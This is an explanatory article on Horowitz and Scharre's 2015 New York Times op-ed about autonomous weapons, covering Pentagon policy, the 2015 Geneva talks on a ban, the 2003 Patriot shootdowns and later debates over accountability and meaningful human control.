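# "The Morality of Robotic War": Horowitz and Scharre's 2015 op-ed on autonomous weapons

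## What is the op-ed, and what debate did it enter?

*The Morality of Robotic War* is an opinion article about autonomous weapons by the political scientist Michael C. Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre, published online by The New York Times on 26 May 2015. Once activated, these weapons can find and attack targets without further human help. Horowitz and Scharre argue that the limits of present technology do not justify a ban, because the technology may well improve. They want governments to start working immediately on how to use the weapons safely and responsibly, and they hold that people must keep their judgment and moral responsibility whenever armies use force.

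The article appeared less than six weeks after diplomats from 90 countries had met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. A coalition of campaigners was pressing those governments for a pre-emptive ban, a treaty that would prohibit the weapons before armies used them widely. The United States already had a written policy that allowed such weapons under certain conditions, and one of the two authors had helped produce it.

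### The authors

Scharre was a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Horowitz's main post was at the University of Pennsylvania, where he was an associate professor of political science. He also held an adjunct position at CNAS, according to the author notes in their February 2015 working paper, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The two directed CNAS's Ethical Autonomy Project, which the MacArthur Foundation funded.

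Both had also worked in the Pentagon. From 2009 to 2012 Scharre led the Defense Department working group that drafted the American policy on autonomy in weapons, according to the biographical note to Scharre and Horowitz's *Should 'Killer Robots' Be Banned?* (2015), published a month after the op-ed. Horowitz spent 2013 in the department's Force Development Office on a fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Horowitz Spends Year at Pentagon*. The policy had already come out by then, so only Scharre had experience drafting it.

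The biographical note in The New York Times listed Horowitz and Scharre's university and think-tank posts but left out their Pentagon ones. The omission matters slightly for how one reads the op-ed, because its proposals for governments are close to what Scharre's group had already written into American policy.

### Autonomous weapons, drones and homing missiles

Horowitz and Scharre define an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets on its own". In military language, to engage a target is to attack it. A drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper does not meet this definition, because a crew on the ground flies it by remote control and decides when to fire.

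Homing missiles are a harder case because they steer themselves after launch. The op-ed has only a sentence or two on them, but Scharre and Horowitz's working paper compares two weapons that destroy enemy radars. The HARM, an American homing missile, has a range of 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. It has no time to search, so the crew must fire it at a particular radar they already know about or waste it. The Israeli Harpy flies at 185 kilometres an hour and can cover 500 kilometres, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. Its operator sends it to a general area, where it flies a search pattern and dives into any radar that fits its criteria. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon, unlike the HARM, because its operator does not know in advance which radar it will hit, even though its sensor need not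 be any more sophisticated.

Some weapons select targets on their own while a person watches and can stop them. Aegis, on American warships, and Patriot, on land, have modes like this for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for a human to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz count these as autonomous weapons under human supervision. They write in the op-ed that "over 30 countries" have such defences, which slightly overstates the count in their working paper. There they write "at least 30" and list exactly 30 countries that either use such a system or are developing one.

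Whether homing missiles counted as autonomous weapons was already in dispute. Some critics had pointed out that a homing missile's seeker could be described as "selecting" the target. Scharre and Horowitz replied that autonomous weapons would then have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century, and the whole debate would be needless. Their working paper therefore used a stricter definition, covering weapons meant to attack targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged". The op-ed returns to the shorter wording, which is reasonable in a newspaper but relies heavily on the phrase "on its own" to distinguish autonomous weapons from homing missiles.

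### The Pentagon's 2012 directive

The shorter wording is also close to the official American definition. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described it as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons.

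The directive's central rule was that designers must let the commanders and operators who decide on an attack exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its glossary did not define "appropriate". Most of the text was about procedure. The armed services had to test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon could not finish its attack within the time its commander intended, it had to break off or request human input. Trained operators had to be able to understand the controls, see the state of the system, and switch its functions on and off. Anyone who authorised or operated such a weapon had to take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

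The approval a weapon needed depended on its use. The Pentagon's ordinary procurement process was enough for semi-autonomous weapons, the class that includes homing missiles. It was also enough for supervised systems that defended a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, as long as they did not select people as targets, and for autonomous systems that used only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. An American version of the Harpy would not have fit any of these categories, so it would have needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the military fielded it. The deputy secretary could waive these requirements, except for the legal review, if there was an urgent military need.

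The directive, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, did not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons outright.

### The campaign for a ban

Two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic had published a 50-page report, "Losing Humanity". Announcing the report, Human Rights Watch called for a treaty completely banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons could not adequately distinguish soldiers from civilians, or judge whether an attack's civilian harm outweighed its military gain. They would feel no compassion, and an autocrat could turn them on his own people. It also argued that leaders who risked fewer of their own troops might go to war more readily, and that courts would struggle to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible when a robot killed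 unlawfully.

Human Rights Watch accepted that the weapons did not yet exist, and reported that many experts expected full autonomy within 20 to 30 years. It wanted an early ban because governments would find the weapons harder to give up once they had invested in them. Only part of its case depends on how good the technology is. That part includes the point about distinguishing soldiers from civilians, which Horowitz and Scharre single out as the one that advocates of a ban "often" make.

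On 23 April 2013, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) in London to press for a ban on autonomous weapons through a treaty and national laws. The subject reached the UN Human Rights Council the following month. In November 2013, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, agreed by consensus to take it up. Campaigners saw a precedent in the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. In *Time to Move From Talk to Action on Killer Robots* (2015), the Campaign reminded delegates that the protocol had banned these lasers before any army fielded them.

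### Geneva, April 2015

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in May 2014. The op-ed mentions the second meeting, held from 13 to 17 April 2015. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, gives a detailed account of that meeting in *Report on Activities* (2015). She wrote as a party to the dispute but recorded the statements of opponents as well as allies.

Wareham's count confirms the op-ed's figure of 90 countries: 76 parties to the treaty, one signatory and 13 states outside it. The "more than 50 NGOs" that called for a ban is also correct as a count of the coalition's members. Human Rights Watch (2015) used the same number that April, and Horowitz and Scharre's working paper gives 54. Wareham counted 50 campaigners in Geneva, from only a dozen of the coalition's member groups. Horowitz and Scharre also write that "dozens" of non-governmental organisations met there, which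 is harder to reconcile with her report. Other organisations attended, including CNAS, but she gives no total that would support "dozens".

Delegates spent much of the week discussing "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase for what a person must know and decide when using a weapon. Of the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate, 18 expressed interest in it. France found the idea too vague, and India said its doubts had deepened since the previous year. The American delegation preferred to talk about human judgment, the term used in the 2012 directive.

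Support for a ban was narrower. Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their calls for one, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them for the first time. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons, but none backed a ban or any other new law. Only the United States and Israel explicitly kept open the option of acquiring them, and no state said it was actively pursuing them.

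Delegates sometimes meant different things by "lethal autonomous weapons". The British delegation said that they "do not exist and may never exist". The CNAS delegation defined them by who selects the target, and said that weapons able to select targets without human intervention already existed.

The campaign wanted the informal talks to become a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which would prepare states to agree in late 2016 to negotiate a new protocol. At least a dozen states supported the formal group. The meeting could not make decisions. Its German chair wrote a report in his personal capacity, and states put off choosing the next steps until November. When the op-ed appeared, the question of a ban was open, though few governments had publicly supported one.

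### From policy papers to a newspaper

Horowitz and Scharre had been invited speakers at the meeting, Scharre on technology and Horowitz on international security. They had also been writing for this audience since the previous autumn. In November 2014 Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (2014), urged states to hold a second round of talks. That month Horowitz and Scharre also wrote a Politico article on how guided weapons had reduced civilian suffering, and introduced it to specialist readers in *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?* (2014). The working paper on definitions followed in February 2015, and a short primer on meaningful human control in March.

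Two more pieces came out around the Geneva meeting. In *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler advised delegates to look next at strategic stability, meaning whether the weapons would make crises between states more dangerous. An article for the website Defense One, which CNAS introduced under the title *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), explained that a government might want autonomous weapons because they react quickly, they can work when an enemy jams radio links, and rivals might get them first.

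Some of the op-ed's central points were already in CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015), which the think tank delivered on the last day in Geneva. In it, CNAS warned against sweeping judgments about the future based on existing technology, described machines as tools that people use lawfully or unlawfully, and used the example of a computer that can tell a rifle from a rake.

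Little in the first half of the op-ed was new to specialists, but more of it would have been new to general readers. The New York Times had run an article on autonomous weapons the previous November, but according to Wareham, the newspaper did not cover the April meeting. Horowitz and Scharre explained the dispute without its acronyms and used familiar comparisons, such as self-driving cars and the stock market. They also devoted most of the second half to the moral question, which their working paper had explicitly left for later.

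The article opens by distinguishing its subject from the sentient robots in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, then in cinemas. It then covers definitions and the Geneva meeting. Horowitz and Scharre next consider the objection that autonomous weapons cannot tell lawful military targets from civilians. They grant it for some situations, point to the missile defences already in service, and state their thesis. They argue that better sensors could spare civilians, as guided bombs already have. But they warn that even weapons that identified targets accurately could fail in conditions their designers had not planned for, or set off fighting that nobody intended. The longest part is about whether anyone would be accountable for a killing by such a weapon, or feel responsible for it. Horowitz and Scharre end by asking that people stay in control of weapons whose behaviour they can predict, and that governments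 work out where human judgment will still be necessary however advanced the machines become.

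## Why did the authors reject a ban based on the technology of the day?

Horowitz and Scharre reject one argument for a ban. It holds that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from lawful targets, that the laws of war require armies to do so, and that states should therefore prohibit the weapons. The reply in The New York Times rests on four premises:

1. Poor discrimination is a real problem in some situations, but not clearly in others.
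2. Over 30 countries already have supervised defences that select and engage rockets and missiles, and these have worked well "without controversy for decades".
3. Future sensors could plausibly tell a person holding a rake from a person holding a rifle, and do it better than people can.
4. Precision-guided weapons have already cut civilian casualties dramatically.

Horowitz and Scharre reach the modest conclusion that a ban should not be based on the technology of 2015. States write treaties to last for decades, so a fault that engineers might fix in ten years is a weak reason for a permanent prohibition. But this reasoning still allows for a temporary moratorium until the weapons pass an agreed test, an option Horowitz and Scharre do not discuss.

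### Defences against rockets

Missile defences are the op-ed's main evidence that discrimination is sometimes no obstacle. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz 2016) describes how short-range defences work. Normally an operator identifies each incoming missile or plane and fires at it. If too many arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which the computer picks the targets and fires until the attack ends or someone uses the override switch.

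These systems disprove the claim that no autonomous weapon can discriminate. But an incoming rocket is easy to classify, because it is fast, heading for the base, and has no civilians aboard. The case for automation is also unusually strong, since a person has no time to approve each shot. Neither condition usually holds for a machine that searches a town for insurgents. The Pentagon's 2012 directive made a similar distinction, exempting supervised defences from the special approval process only if they did not select people as targets. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey from a Stockholm peace research institute, likewise treats air defences, robotic sentry guns and loitering weapons as separate classes.

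"Without controversy" is also too strong. Later in the op-ed, Horowitz and Scharre bring up the American Patriot system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

Nine months later, Scharre (2016) gave a better example for their first premise in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He wrote that armies could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in places without civilians, against military vehicles or under the sea, if they limited the area and the time. Horowitz thought the risk was much greater for drones that patrol in search of insurgents.

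### Rakes and rifles

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that the sensors that keep a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians might also help a robotic weapon avoid civilians. But a car has to detect and avoid all people, while a weapon has to distinguish those it may attack from those it may not.

Recognising a rifle is only part of judging whether someone is a lawful target. A uniformed soldier holding a rake normally is one, while a farmer who carries a rifle to scare off thieves is a civilian. The premise is therefore reasonable as a forecast about perception, but it leaves open how much of the legal judgment can rest on perception, which is what most of the later dispute is about.

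### What the bombing figures measure

The op-ed's historical evidence is that bombs have become far more accurate. In the Second World War, a bomb had a 50 percent chance of landing within half a mile of its target, and bombs are now "accurate within five feet".

The first number is a circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the bombs land. Horowitz and Scharre give no percentage for the second, but it is probably the same measure. If misses follow the same bell curve in every direction, the chance of landing within a distance R is 1 − 2^(−(R/C)²), where C is the circular error probable. When C is five feet, about 94 percent of the bombs land within ten feet and nearly all within fifteen. Going from half a mile, or 2,640 feet, to five feet divides the radius by 528 and the area of the circle by almost 280,000.

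Half a mile is near the high end of estimates for bombing error during the war. An American air plan from 1942, *AWPD 42 Tab C*, gives average errors of between 390 and 2,890 feet for bombing German-occupied Europe from above 20,000 feet. Air Force Magazine (2008) puts the average for 1943 at 1,200 feet. Average error is not the same measure as circular error probable, but the two differ by only about six percent if errors follow a bell curve. Even starting from 1,200 feet, the area of the circle has shrunk more than 50,000-fold, so the correction barely weakens the argument.

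The bigger difficulty is that both numbers measure the distance from an aim point that a person chose. A bomb that lands within five feet of its aim point still kills the wrong family if that person chose the wrong house. A good example in Horowitz's 2016 essay is the Israeli Harpy, which will destroy a radar whether the radar stands on a military base or on top of a school. However accurate the Harpy is, it doesn't make the distinction that would protect the children. The history of guided bombs is good evidence that automating the steering of weapons can save civilians, but much weaker evidence that automating the choice of target can.

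Horowitz and Scharre also say guidance has saved so many lives that Human Rights Watch has "suggested" it is a war crime to fire unguided weapons into populated areas. They give no source, but the most likely one is Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2014), about Grad rockets that killed at least 16 civilians in and around Donetsk that July. Crews cannot target Grads accurately and often fire them in salvos to saturate a wide area. Human Rights Watch said that using such indiscriminate rockets in populated areas violated the laws of war and "may amount to war crimes". If this was the source, the op-ed applied a finding about one kind of artillery rocket to unguided weapons in general. It also replaced "may" with "is", though "suggested" softens the claim a little.

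### Brittleness

Horowitz and Scharre argue that machines might one day discriminate well, but they grant that this would not make the machines safe. Their first worry is brittleness. Software follows its instructions exactly, so it is reliable in the conditions its designers expected. In other conditions it keeps following them, whereas a person might notice that something was wrong. Scharre's example is an alarm clock set for p.m. instead of a.m.

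Scharre explains in his 2016 report why this matters more for weapons that choose their own targets. The damage from a failure depends on how dangerous the task is and how long it takes a person to step in. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each engagement, so an operator who sees it go wrong can stop it before the next one. An autonomous weapon might keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type would probably share the flaw, so many could fail together, and an enemy who discovered the flaw could trigger it on purpose. Testing reduces the risk, but a complex system can interact with its surroundings in too many ways for engineers to check them all. Scharre concludes that such accidents may be unlikely in any one year but are inevitable over a long enough period.

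### Flash war

The second worry involves two sides, and Horowitz and Scharre compare it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. According to regulators, one large investor had started a program to sell stock-index futures at a rate tied to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold many of them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, while other buyers withdrew. A five-second pause in futures trading stopped the slide in that market.

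A flash war would follow the same pattern. Suppose two rival navies send autonomous boats to patrol the same strait. One navy's software treats a fast approach as a threat and moves to block it. The other navy's software treats the block as an attack and fires, and more boats join in on both sides. Each program has worked as its designers intended. Horowitz and Scharre point out that militaries are unlikely to share their algorithms with competitors, so neither navy could have tested its boats against the other's. The fighting might be well under way before either side's commanders understood it.

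If anything, the comparison with the stock market understates the danger. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy in 2018 that exchanges have circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but that battlefields have none. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades of the 2010 flash crash, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

These two dangers make the case against a ban weaker than the op-ed suggests. Better sensors would not remove either danger, so concerns about them are not limited to the technology of the day. No country can prevent flash war alone, since even a careful navy may encounter a careless one, and shared risks of this kind are a standard reason for treaties.

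The treaty could stop short of a complete ban. States might agree to keep autonomous weapons away from contested borders, or to require a human decision before the first shot. A ban might also miss part of the danger. The American officers Price, Walker and Wiley (2018) imagined a flash war between the United States and China that ended in a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. Their story is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely such a war is, but it illustrates how fast software can mislead commanders without firing anything itself.

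### Human Rights Watch's reply

One of the main disagreements between Horowitz and Scharre and campaigners for a ban is whether narrower limits would hold. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, addresses 16 contentions from critics of a ban, and the first two are close to the op-ed's premises.

The first argument is that the weapons could eventually comply with the laws of war. Human Rights Watch accepts that sensors and processing will probably improve, but answers that telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, also means judging intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. Fighters often make this harder by trying to pass as civilians. The law's proportionality rule also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military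 advantage. The usual test is what a reasonable military commander would do in the circumstances at the moment of attack. A programmer cannot foresee those circumstances years earlier, and a commander who launches the weapon hours before the attack may not know them either.

The op-ed doesn't answer the point about proportionality, which it never mentions. A machine could tell every rifle from every rake and still be unable to judge whether destroying a lorry was worth the risk to the family next door.

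The second argument is that armies could limit the weapons to uses that would be lawful, such as fighting in deserts or the deep sea, or intercepting rockets. Human Rights Watch responds by pointing to cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Their defenders argued that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but armies then used them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

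This is a serious objection to relying on good intentions, but the comparison is imperfect. Rocket interception had been routine for decades when Human Rights Watch wrote, so it is hardly a hypothetical case. An interceptor that can only recognise incoming missiles is also harder than a cluster bomb to misuse against a village. The objection is stronger for general-purpose drones, because a software update could allow a drone designed to hunt tanks to attack a wider range of targets.

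### Heller and his critics

The dispute has since become more technical. In 2023 the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defended a stronger version of the op-ed's forecast in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do.

Heller's main legal point is that discrimination depends on intentions much less often than critics say. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and surrender consists of visible acts, such as raising one's hands or waving a white flag. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and their actions are usually enough to show that they are doing so. Heller therefore sees discrimination as mostly a problem of recognising objects and behaviour.

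Heller tests this on a case from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. If the guns look like toys, Heller thinks a machine is at least as likely as a person to recognise them. If they look real and the mother shouts nothing clear, he concedes that a human would be better at seeing that the children are playing. He then imagines a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a friend die, and argues that this soldier may well shoot. On proportionality, Heller admits that machines will struggle to assess military advantage, but he doubts that soldiers do it well.

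Some of his technical evidence is weak. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 percent accuracy, and a security product that recognised certain types of weapon with "nearly 95%" certainty. Schwarz and Renic pointed out in their reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (May 2025), that the second number came from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. They argue that we can learn little from results in such settings about a battlefield, where the enemy hides and the data differ from anything in training. They call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform people "an article of faith".

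Even a detector that really was 95 percent accurate could be dangerous. Suppose that ten people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed, and the detector is right 95 percent of the time for both the armed and the unarmed. It will flag nine or ten of the armed people and about 50 of the unarmed, so roughly five out of every six people it flags will be harmless.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the legal scholar Marta Bo questioned the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. States have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful, and without statistics on human targeting errors there is little basis for comparison. She also argued that people and software increasingly choose targets together. Her main examples are the Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used to propose targets. One source told the magazine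 +972 that staff spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male.

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each strike. Its use is still some of the closest evidence from the field, and it suggests that human approval may add little. There is less evidence on weapons that do attack alone. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, Scharre reports a Ukrainian company's claim that its Saker Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Even if true, the claim would not show how well the drone distinguished soldiers from civilians. Heller himself notes that the Russian Lancet and Ukrainian Punisher drones normally have a human supervisor, and that it is unclear whether either has operated fully autonomously.

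Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepted that company claims deserve "a large grain of salt". He restated his test as a relative one, under which an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if its state shows that the weapon would obey the law at least as well as human soldiers. He expected that machines might pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but in dense cities perhaps only after decades, or never. He also argued that soldiers are hard to improve, partly because no training exercise can reproduce the fear of death.

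This position is more careful than the op-ed's because it specifies who has to prove what. It also brings Heller closer to his critics than the tone of the exchange suggests. If no state can yet produce the comparison that Bo says is missing, no state may yet use the weapons among civilians under Heller's own rule.

### Dignity

One objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine violates a person's dignity by killing them, because people have a right to be killed only by someone who has chosen to do it. Human Rights Watch has put this in terms of algorithms that "reduce people to data points". Even a perfect sensor would not answer this objection, because it does not depend on error rates. The op-ed barely touches on it. Horowitz and Scharre do write that humans should make decisions about taking human lives, but they are concerned there more with the conscience of those who kill than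 with any wrong done to the people killed.

Horowitz addresses the objection in his 2016 essay. He grants that it has moral force and that there is "something unnerving" about machines deciding to kill. But he suspects that it romanticises war, and asks why a quick death from a machine's bullet should be worse than being bludgeoned, set on fire or hit by a cruise missile. He adds that armies have long killed impersonally, as at the Somme, where the British had nearly 60,000 casualties on the first day.

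This shows that the objection applies to much of modern war, but someone who firmly believes in it could accept that conclusion. Heller makes a similar argument at greater length and admits that in the end one either accepts the premises about dignity or does not.

Horowitz thinks the objection is weak against a missile that a person launches at a known kind of target, stronger against a drone or vehicle that determines whether to use force, and strongest against software that plans whole operations. His example of the middle case is an improved Harpy that could check whether a radar stood on a hospital before attacking. It would spare more civilians than the existing Harpy but also leave more of the decision to the machine.

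## What did the authors mean by keeping humans responsible?

Horowitz and Scharre do not think a machine becomes a moral agent, however much of the targeting it takes over. In The New York Times, they describe autonomous systems as "machines that people operate". When a soldier fires a rifle, the soldier is the one who obeys or breaks the laws of war. They apply the same rule to weapons that choose their own targets, so the operator must make sure that using such a weapon is lawful.

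Under this rule, the question is whether a person can use an autonomous weapon lawfully, rather than the usual one of whether the weapon can comply with the law. The answer depends on where and when the weapon is used as well as on its sensors. But the rule only establishes who ought to be responsible, and Horowitz and Scharre worry that people may stop accepting that responsibility.

### Accountability and responsibility

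Horowitz and Scharre use "responsibility" to mean a person's moral ownership of a killing, which should exist even when nothing has gone wrong. They treat accountability as a separate problem that arises after an accident, when it is unclear who is to blame. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a military radar, as its operator hoped, and kills the three soldiers inside. The attack is lawful and nobody will investigate it, but Horowitz and Scharre would still want some person to regard the deaths as their own doing.

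Horowitz and Scharre use the example of a fighter pilot, who knows she is responsible for the missile she launches, even though she often cannot recall it and it may home in on the target by itself. If the strike turns out to be illegal, her accountability depends on whether the cause was an unpredictable malfunction or something she should have foreseen. Autonomy could undermine this responsibility if an operator cannot predict what a complicated weapon will do, or if she comes to see the killing as the weapon's doing and not her own.

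These problems need different solutions. Training might teach operators how a weapon works, but someone who understands it perfectly can still feel like a bystander to what it does. Horowitz and Scharre give little evidence on how likely such detachment is. They mention "numerous sources" suggesting that drone pilots are not morally detached from war, but name none. Even if those sources are right, drone crews decide on each shot, so their experience is a poor guide to how people would feel after launching a weapon that selects its own targets.

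Horowitz and Scharre fear what they call a responsibility vacuum, in which autonomous weapons kill people and no person is clearly responsible. An operator might misunderstand the weapon because of bad training or poor design. The weapon might also behave in a way its designers could not have anticipated, making it hard to blame the engineer. Testers might have missed something, or the world might be too complex for anyone to foresee every problem. The op-ed's only real example is the American Patriot system.

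### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Like other missile defences, Patriot has both an automatic mode and one in which a person must authorise each shot. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the Army used the two modes. He is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, and he led the Army's study of the human failures behind the shootdowns.

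On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

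The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributory factors that the British inquiry found. Patriot's software used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, based on types from around the world instead of the ones Iraq had, and the descending Tornado met them. The Army had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but not to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They also lacked one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the factors,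 but there the word means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18 near Karbala. According to Hawley, commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby, apparently so that crews could check again before firing, but had left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode, this had the effect of an order to fire. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor's seeker picked up White's plane.

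The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different, official account. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the plane itself for a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. Hawley's account, in which nobody decided to fire, is much closer to what Horowitz and Scharre fear than the official one, in which somebody decided to fire but was wrong about the target.

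Conditions in the war made such errors likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Over 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises.

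The Army had also received warnings. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007) describes a series of tests in which Patriot misclassified targets, a weakness that the Army never worked into its training. Crews practised routines more than judgment, and inexperienced soldiers often held key posts. The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot too lethal for people with such limited training. Hawley traced the operators' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He had described the dangers in a 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

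Horowitz and Scharre write that "no one was held responsible." The public record supports them on punishment. Investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. Central Command also decided against discipline over White's death. But Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended giving the tactical director a formal reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight. He thought this unfair, because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the crew responsible either.

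The op-ed partly attributes the lack of blame to an environment that nobody had anticipated. Given the warnings, this is too generous to the Army. Many of the dangers were foreseeable, though the operators were not the people best placed to foresee them. None of these accounts mentions a penalty for anyone higher up.

This outcome could have been different. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 near the Red Sea (The War Zone, *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). The Navy relieved the ship's captain the next month but has declined to say what else it did to hold people accountable, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

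### Is Patriot the right example?

Horowitz and Scharre say the real challenge is responsibility, "not just accountability". Yet both Patriot shootdowns were accidents, and the difficulty afterwards was deciding whom to blame, which Horowitz and Scharre themselves define as an accountability problem. Two months before the op-ed, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre 2015) cited Patriot as a real case of an "accountability gap". The other ways the op-ed says a responsibility vacuum could arise also involve mistakes or surprises. It never describes an attack that goes as planned and still leaves nobody feeling responsible.

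Patriot does support their point indirectly. Scharre quotes Army researchers who found that operators had in effect ceded control to the machine. The crews that shot down the Iraqi missiles had presumably trusted the system just as much, but it identified those targets correctly, so nobody noticed how little the crews were deciding. The lack of human judgment hardly matters morally when the target is a missile, but it would matter in every strike, including the lawful ones, if an army brought the same habits to weapons that attack people.

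Scharre also draws a more hopeful lesson, that the operators made mistakes but were still able to halt the system before it shot down more friendly aircraft. Further losses were a real danger, since soon after the Tornado was shot down, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his plane.

### Remedies and meaningful human control

The op-ed proposes three safeguards. Weapons should behave predictably, like a bullet, which follows a known path even though nobody can call it back. They should have enough autonomy for the approved mission "and nothing more". Operators should be confident that they are acting lawfully, given what they know about the weapon, the target and the context.

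Most of the answer comes from the March primer, which tries to define "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. Horowitz and Scharre use an example from earlier writers to show what the phrase rules out. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

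They also reject standards that they consider impossibly high. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on the issue, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that armies have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can abort a thrown rock. They settle on three components:

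1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

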